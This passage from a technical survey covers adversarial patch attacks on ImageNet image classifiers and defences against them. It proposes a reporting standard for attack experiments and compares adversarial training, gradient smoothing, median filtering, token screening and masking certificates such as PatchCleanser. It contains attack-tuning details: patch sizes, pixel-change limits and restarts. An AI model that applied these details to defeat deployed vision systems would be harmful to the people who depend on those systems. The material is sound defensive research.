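A related mistake is to apply the limit on colour changes after the image has been standardised. ImageNet networks usually standardise colours before the first layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by about 0.225. A limit of 0.1 applied after this step allows a change of only about 0.02 in the original image. Shirian and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the standardisation as part of the classifier and applying all limits to the original colour values.

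A weak search can also make an attack seem to do better under a tighter limit. One of the L1 attacks on ViT-B/16 succeeded on 78.8% of images with a cap of 32/255, 15 points more than with no cap. Restarts reduce such errors. On 700 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, going from one run to five raised the same attack's success from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255, which halved the capped attack's apparent advantage.

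The choice of target class can shift the whole curve of attack success against patch area. Karmon and colleagues' 2% patches worked much better for baseball than for volcano, so an experiment with baseball alone would suggest a smaller minimum area than one with volcano alone. Results for "toaster", the usual choice since Brown and colleagues, may not hold for other classes.

### A reporting standard

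A study of how patch size trades off against magnitude could use these settings for a classifier that takes 224 by 224 images:

1. Attack at least 1,000 validation images that the network classifies correctly, spread over all classes, and report its clean accuracy on the full set.
2. Use squares with sides of 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels, which cover 0.13%, 0.5%, 2.0% and 8.2% of the image.
3. For each square, run the attack with limits of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 255 steps of 1/255. Enforce the limit and the valid range after every step, and report the median change actually made.
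4. Report untargeted and targeted success separately. For targeted attacks, draw a random target for each image and count a success only when the target comes top. Give results for any confidence threshold in addition.
5. Let the attack choose the position, and also report its success at random positions.
6. Use at least five restarts from different colours and positions. Repeat a sample of the attacks with ten times as many steps to check that success has stopped rising.
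7. Run a control with random colours under the same magnitude limit. Try as many positions for the control as for the attack, because even a harmless patch gets lucky with enough attempts.

If an attack fools the network on an image, that image should also count as a success for any larger square that contains the original one and for any looser limit. This removes apparent drops in success caused only by a poor search.

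The main runs take 56 million gradient steps: 28 combinations of size and limit, two goals, 1,000 images, five restarts and 200 steps per run. At 1,000 gradient steps per second, they take about 16 hours, not counting the extra runs for choosing positions and checking convergence.

For each patch size and attack goal, the main result should be the smallest limit on pixel change at which the attack fools the classifier on half of the images, and the smallest at which it does so on 90%. The linear account predicts that these limits grow by a factor of four from each patch size to the next smaller one. If they consistently grow by more, small patches need even larger changes than predicted.

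## Which defences exploit large changes or small areas?

A patch attacker makes large changes in a small area, and a defender can exploit either fact. Filters and detectors rely on the traces that large changes leave, so they can miss a patch that leaves few. Masking defences rely only on the patch being small, and for some images they guarantee the right label whatever colours the patch contains. Adversarial training on small changes spread across the whole image exploits neither fact, although it may raise the number of pixels an attacker needs.

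### Training on small dense changes

In adversarial training, a developer attacks each training image, usually changing each colour value by no more than a small limit such as 4/255, and trains the network to label the result correctly. A patch changes a few values by much more than this limit, so a patched image lies outside the range that the training covered.

By the earlier linear estimate, if a network just withstands dense changes of 4/255 and its gradient is spread evenly, a patch must cover at least 3.1% of the image to fool it. But dense robustness limits only the total gradient, not the share that falls on a few pixels. If two pixels together accounted for 3.1% of the gradient, changing only those two could be enough to fool the network.

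Nemcovsky and colleagues ran their trimming attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The attack succeeded on every image with 224 scattered pixels, or 0.45% of the image, while 128 pixels were enough on the standard ResNet-50. This suggests that adversarial training raises the number of pixels needed, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the published results use only powers of two and 224. The smallest sufficient budget is between 65 and 128 pixels for the standard network and between 129 and 224 for the adversarially trained one.

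Adversarial training may weaken compact changes more than changes to single pixels. Changing 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 blocks was much less effective than changing single pixels on the adversarially trained network, but only somewhat less effective on the standard network. Adversarially trained networks also resisted the ready-made patches of Pintor and colleagues fairly well, but those patches were made using other networks.

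A developer can also train a network directly on images with patches or scattered pixel changes. The patch-trained CIFAR-10 network of Rao and colleagues still had an error rate of 57.2% after a long attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies scattered-pixel attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32 by 32 images in 100 classes. The networks trained on attacks that could change up to 60 pixels, then faced attacks that could change up to 10, about 1% of the image. One network kept 41.6% accuracy under attack. An improved version of the training raised this to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67.0% to 64.3%.

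The choice of attack mattered more than the improved training. The SAIF attack left the first network with 60.9% accuracy, while the black-box attack Sparse-RS left it with 41.6%. A developer who tested only with SAIF would have overestimated the network's robustness by 19 percentage points.

### Looking for the traces of large changes

Patches often contain sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, reduce these contrasts before the classifier receives the image. "Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, not the classifier's response to a change. The method has three steps:

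1. Measure the contrast at every pixel and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and select those with an average contrast above 0.1.
3. Inside the selected blocks, multiply each pixel by 1 − 2.3g, where g is its contrast, and replace any negative multiplier with zero.

A pixel with a contrast of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with a contrast above 0.43 turns black. Naseer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with targeted patches made by the method of Karmon and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet:

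| Defence | No patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Median filter, 3 pixels wide | 70.6% | 63.9% | 62.2% | 59.8% |
| Rounding to eight colour levels | 72.8% | 13.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Rounding did almost nothing, as the size of the changes would suggest. Rounding to eight levels moves a value by at most 0.07, which can erase a faint dense perturbation but hardly affects a pixel that has changed by half the range.

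Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack designed to bypass preprocessing, and found that their method resisted it better than the alternatives they tested. But according to *MRCert*, later experiments showed that this defence is vulnerable too.

More recent defences apply similar ideas to transformers. In Filtered-ViT, Khanal and colleagues put a median filter before the network. The filter replaces each pixel's colour with the one closest overall to its neighbours' colours, so an isolated extreme pixel takes on the colour of its surroundings. It does this in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, then combines the results, giving more weight to windows whose colours agree. A transformer then classifies many copies of the image, each with most of the picture hidden, and the most common label becomes the final answer.

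| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT (voting without the filter) |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The filter gained 15 points against four small patches but only 1.4 against a single patch with the same total area. One likely reason is that near the middle of a large patch, the filter's 7-pixel-wide window contains only patch pixels. The window includes some of the original picture for 47% of the pixels in a 22 by 22 patch, compared with 25% in a 45 by 45 patch.

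These results may also be optimistic, because Khanal and colleagues placed the patches in the corners and didn't adapt them to the filter. The filter can use an attention map of the whole image, which would let a patch influence pixels outside itself. It is therefore safer to read the figures as results against one particular attack than as a guarantee, even though the formula for robust accuracy resembles one.

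In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for unusual tokens instead of unusual pixels. They turn the numbers in each token into a probability distribution and compare it with a reference distribution from clean images. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The defence then alters the most unusual tokens with a random combination of three operations, such as capping their size, before the transformer processes them. It needs no extra training.

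The defence raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet images with a 40 by 40 patch from 3.6% to 78.8%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images only from 80.5% to 80.1%. An attack adapted to the defence reduced accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline.

The defence aims to alter the tokens under at least half of the patch, which takes four or more tokens for a 40 by 40 patch. This does not guarantee that the attack fails, because Lovisotto and colleagues fooled a ViT-B almost every time with a patch the size of one token. The published tables also contain errors. One accuracy is 100.3%, and most of the results for multiple patches are identical to those for a different attack with a single patch.

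Less conspicuous patches generally weaken defences that look for such traces.

### Voting and masking

A defence that relies only on the patch's area can offer a guarantee. In the voting method that Filtered-ViT builds on, each copy of the image might show only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide. A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 such strips if they wrap around the edges, and a patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. At worst, the attacker cuts the right class's lead by 100 by switching 50 votes from it to its nearest rival. If the right class leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that width can change the result. But the network has to recognise objects from only 8% of the picture.

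Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide a small part of the picture instead and keep the rest. For a 32 by 32 patch, or 2% of the image, they use 36 square masks in six rows of six. Each mask is 64 pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it lies. The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the 36 masked images.
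2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add each of the 36 masks to it as a second mask.
4. If all 36 of these doubly masked images also give that minority label, return it.
5. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks. Counting a mask paired with itself, there are 666 pairs to check. If all 666 labels are right, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer:

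- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the whole patch and the classifier labels that image correctly.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the right label.
- If a wrong label has the majority, the right label is in the minority. The mask that hides the patch passes the second round, so the defence never has to fall back on the majority.

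This proof doesn't depend on the patch's colours, because a masked pixel has the same value whatever was underneath. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the colours were outside the valid range or the attacker knew exactly how the defence works.

### What the guarantee costs

With ViT-B/16, PatchCleanser lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 84.8% to 83.9% when the assumed patch covers 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy, the share of images for which the guarantee holds and the label is right, is 62.1%. It falls to 59.0% for a 3% patch, 46.1% for a 64 by 64 pixel patch (8.2%) and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 pixel patch (25%).

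Most of the computation goes into classifying the many masked images. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy for a 2% patch to 44.3%. Fewer masks have to be larger to leave no gaps. With nine masks, for example, each would be 96 pixels wide and hide 18% of the image.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training on masked images raised this to 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Against actual patches, accuracy was 76.6% with no defence, 74.6% with the original defence and 85.7% with the defence trained on masked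 images.

### The best certified results

Recent papers report the following ImageNet results, all with vision transformers. PatchCURE is a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, and VOT uses voting. The figures for both come from tests in *MRCert* (2026).

| Defence | Assumed patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CertMask* | 1% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| *CertMask* | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
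| *CertMask* | 3% | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| PatchCURE | 16 by 16 (0.5%) | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | 32 by 32 (2.0%) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| *MRCert* | 16 by 16 (0.5%) | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| *MRCert* | 32 by 32 (2.0%) | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| VOT | 16 by 16 (0.5%) | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| VOT | 32 by 32 (2.0%) | 71.4% | 41.2% |

*CertMask* reports the highest figures, but its theorems don't establish them. The theorems prove that a set number of masks, six in the main tests, will hide any patch of the assumed size, but not that the final vote then returns the right label. When the masked images disagree, the method looks for a label that appears exactly six times and otherwise takes the majority label.

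For a 32 by 32 patch and masks 48 pixels wide, the published formula gives 1,176 masks. Suppose the classifier gives the right label under the six masks that hide the patch and under a seventh that hides most of it, but gives the same wrong label under the other 1,169. The right label then appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times, and the majority label is wrong.

The method uses one round of masking, but it needs 1,176 masked images, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666. Its 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues certified for detecting a 2% patch, which is easier than recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies this easier goal, also with 32 by 32 patches as its standard ImageNet setting.

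A more trustworthy figure for label recovery is the 64.9% that *CertMask* quotes for MSGreedyCutout, an older method that trains the classifier to tolerate masks. That figure is for a patch covering 2% of the image, and the method's clean accuracy is 82.4%.

*MRCert* certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE, but can also certify images that already contain a patch. PatchCleanser's check can't do this when the patch has changed the label, because a mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the masked and unmasked images get different labels. *MRCert* uses up to four masks at once to allow for the existing patch and another one. In a test with real attacks, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the successfully attacked images with 16 by 16 patches and 24.8% with 32 by 32 patches, while PatchCURE certified none. Running *MRCert* on the full validation set took 34 hours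 on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Why a certificate for 2% doesn't cover 5%

PatchCleanser's masks for a 2% patch are too small and too far apart for a 50 by 50 patch, which covers 5% of the image. A 64-pixel mask that starts at column 33 hides a 50-pixel-wide patch only if the patch starts between columns 33 and 47. Along each axis, the six mask positions can hide the patch at 90 of its 175 possible starting points, so some mask hides the whole patch in only (90/175)² = 26% of positions. In the other 74%, every masked image still contains part of the patch, so the proof fails at its first step.

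The classifier might still give the right answer, but the defender would have to repeat the check with larger masks to guarantee it. For a 50 by 50 patch, Xiang and colleagues' formula gives masks 79 pixels wide, which hide 12% of the image instead of 8%. Some images that passed the old check will probably fail the new one.

The shape and number of patches matter as well as their total area. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 images against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, including a thin line across the whole picture. They certified 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. Hiding two patches takes two masks at once, and the certification check then has to apply four masks at once.

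The guarantee doesn't cover scattered pixels, even when the attacker changes far fewer of them. A mask 64 pixels wide can't hide two pixels in opposite corners of the picture, so a certificate for any square of 1,024 pixels doesn't cover a change to just those two. Adding more masks wouldn't solve the problem for 224 scattered pixels. The attacker could spread them so widely that the defender would have to hide most or all of the picture to cover them with the 36 large masks. With single-pixel masks, the defender would have to try more than 10^600 combinations.
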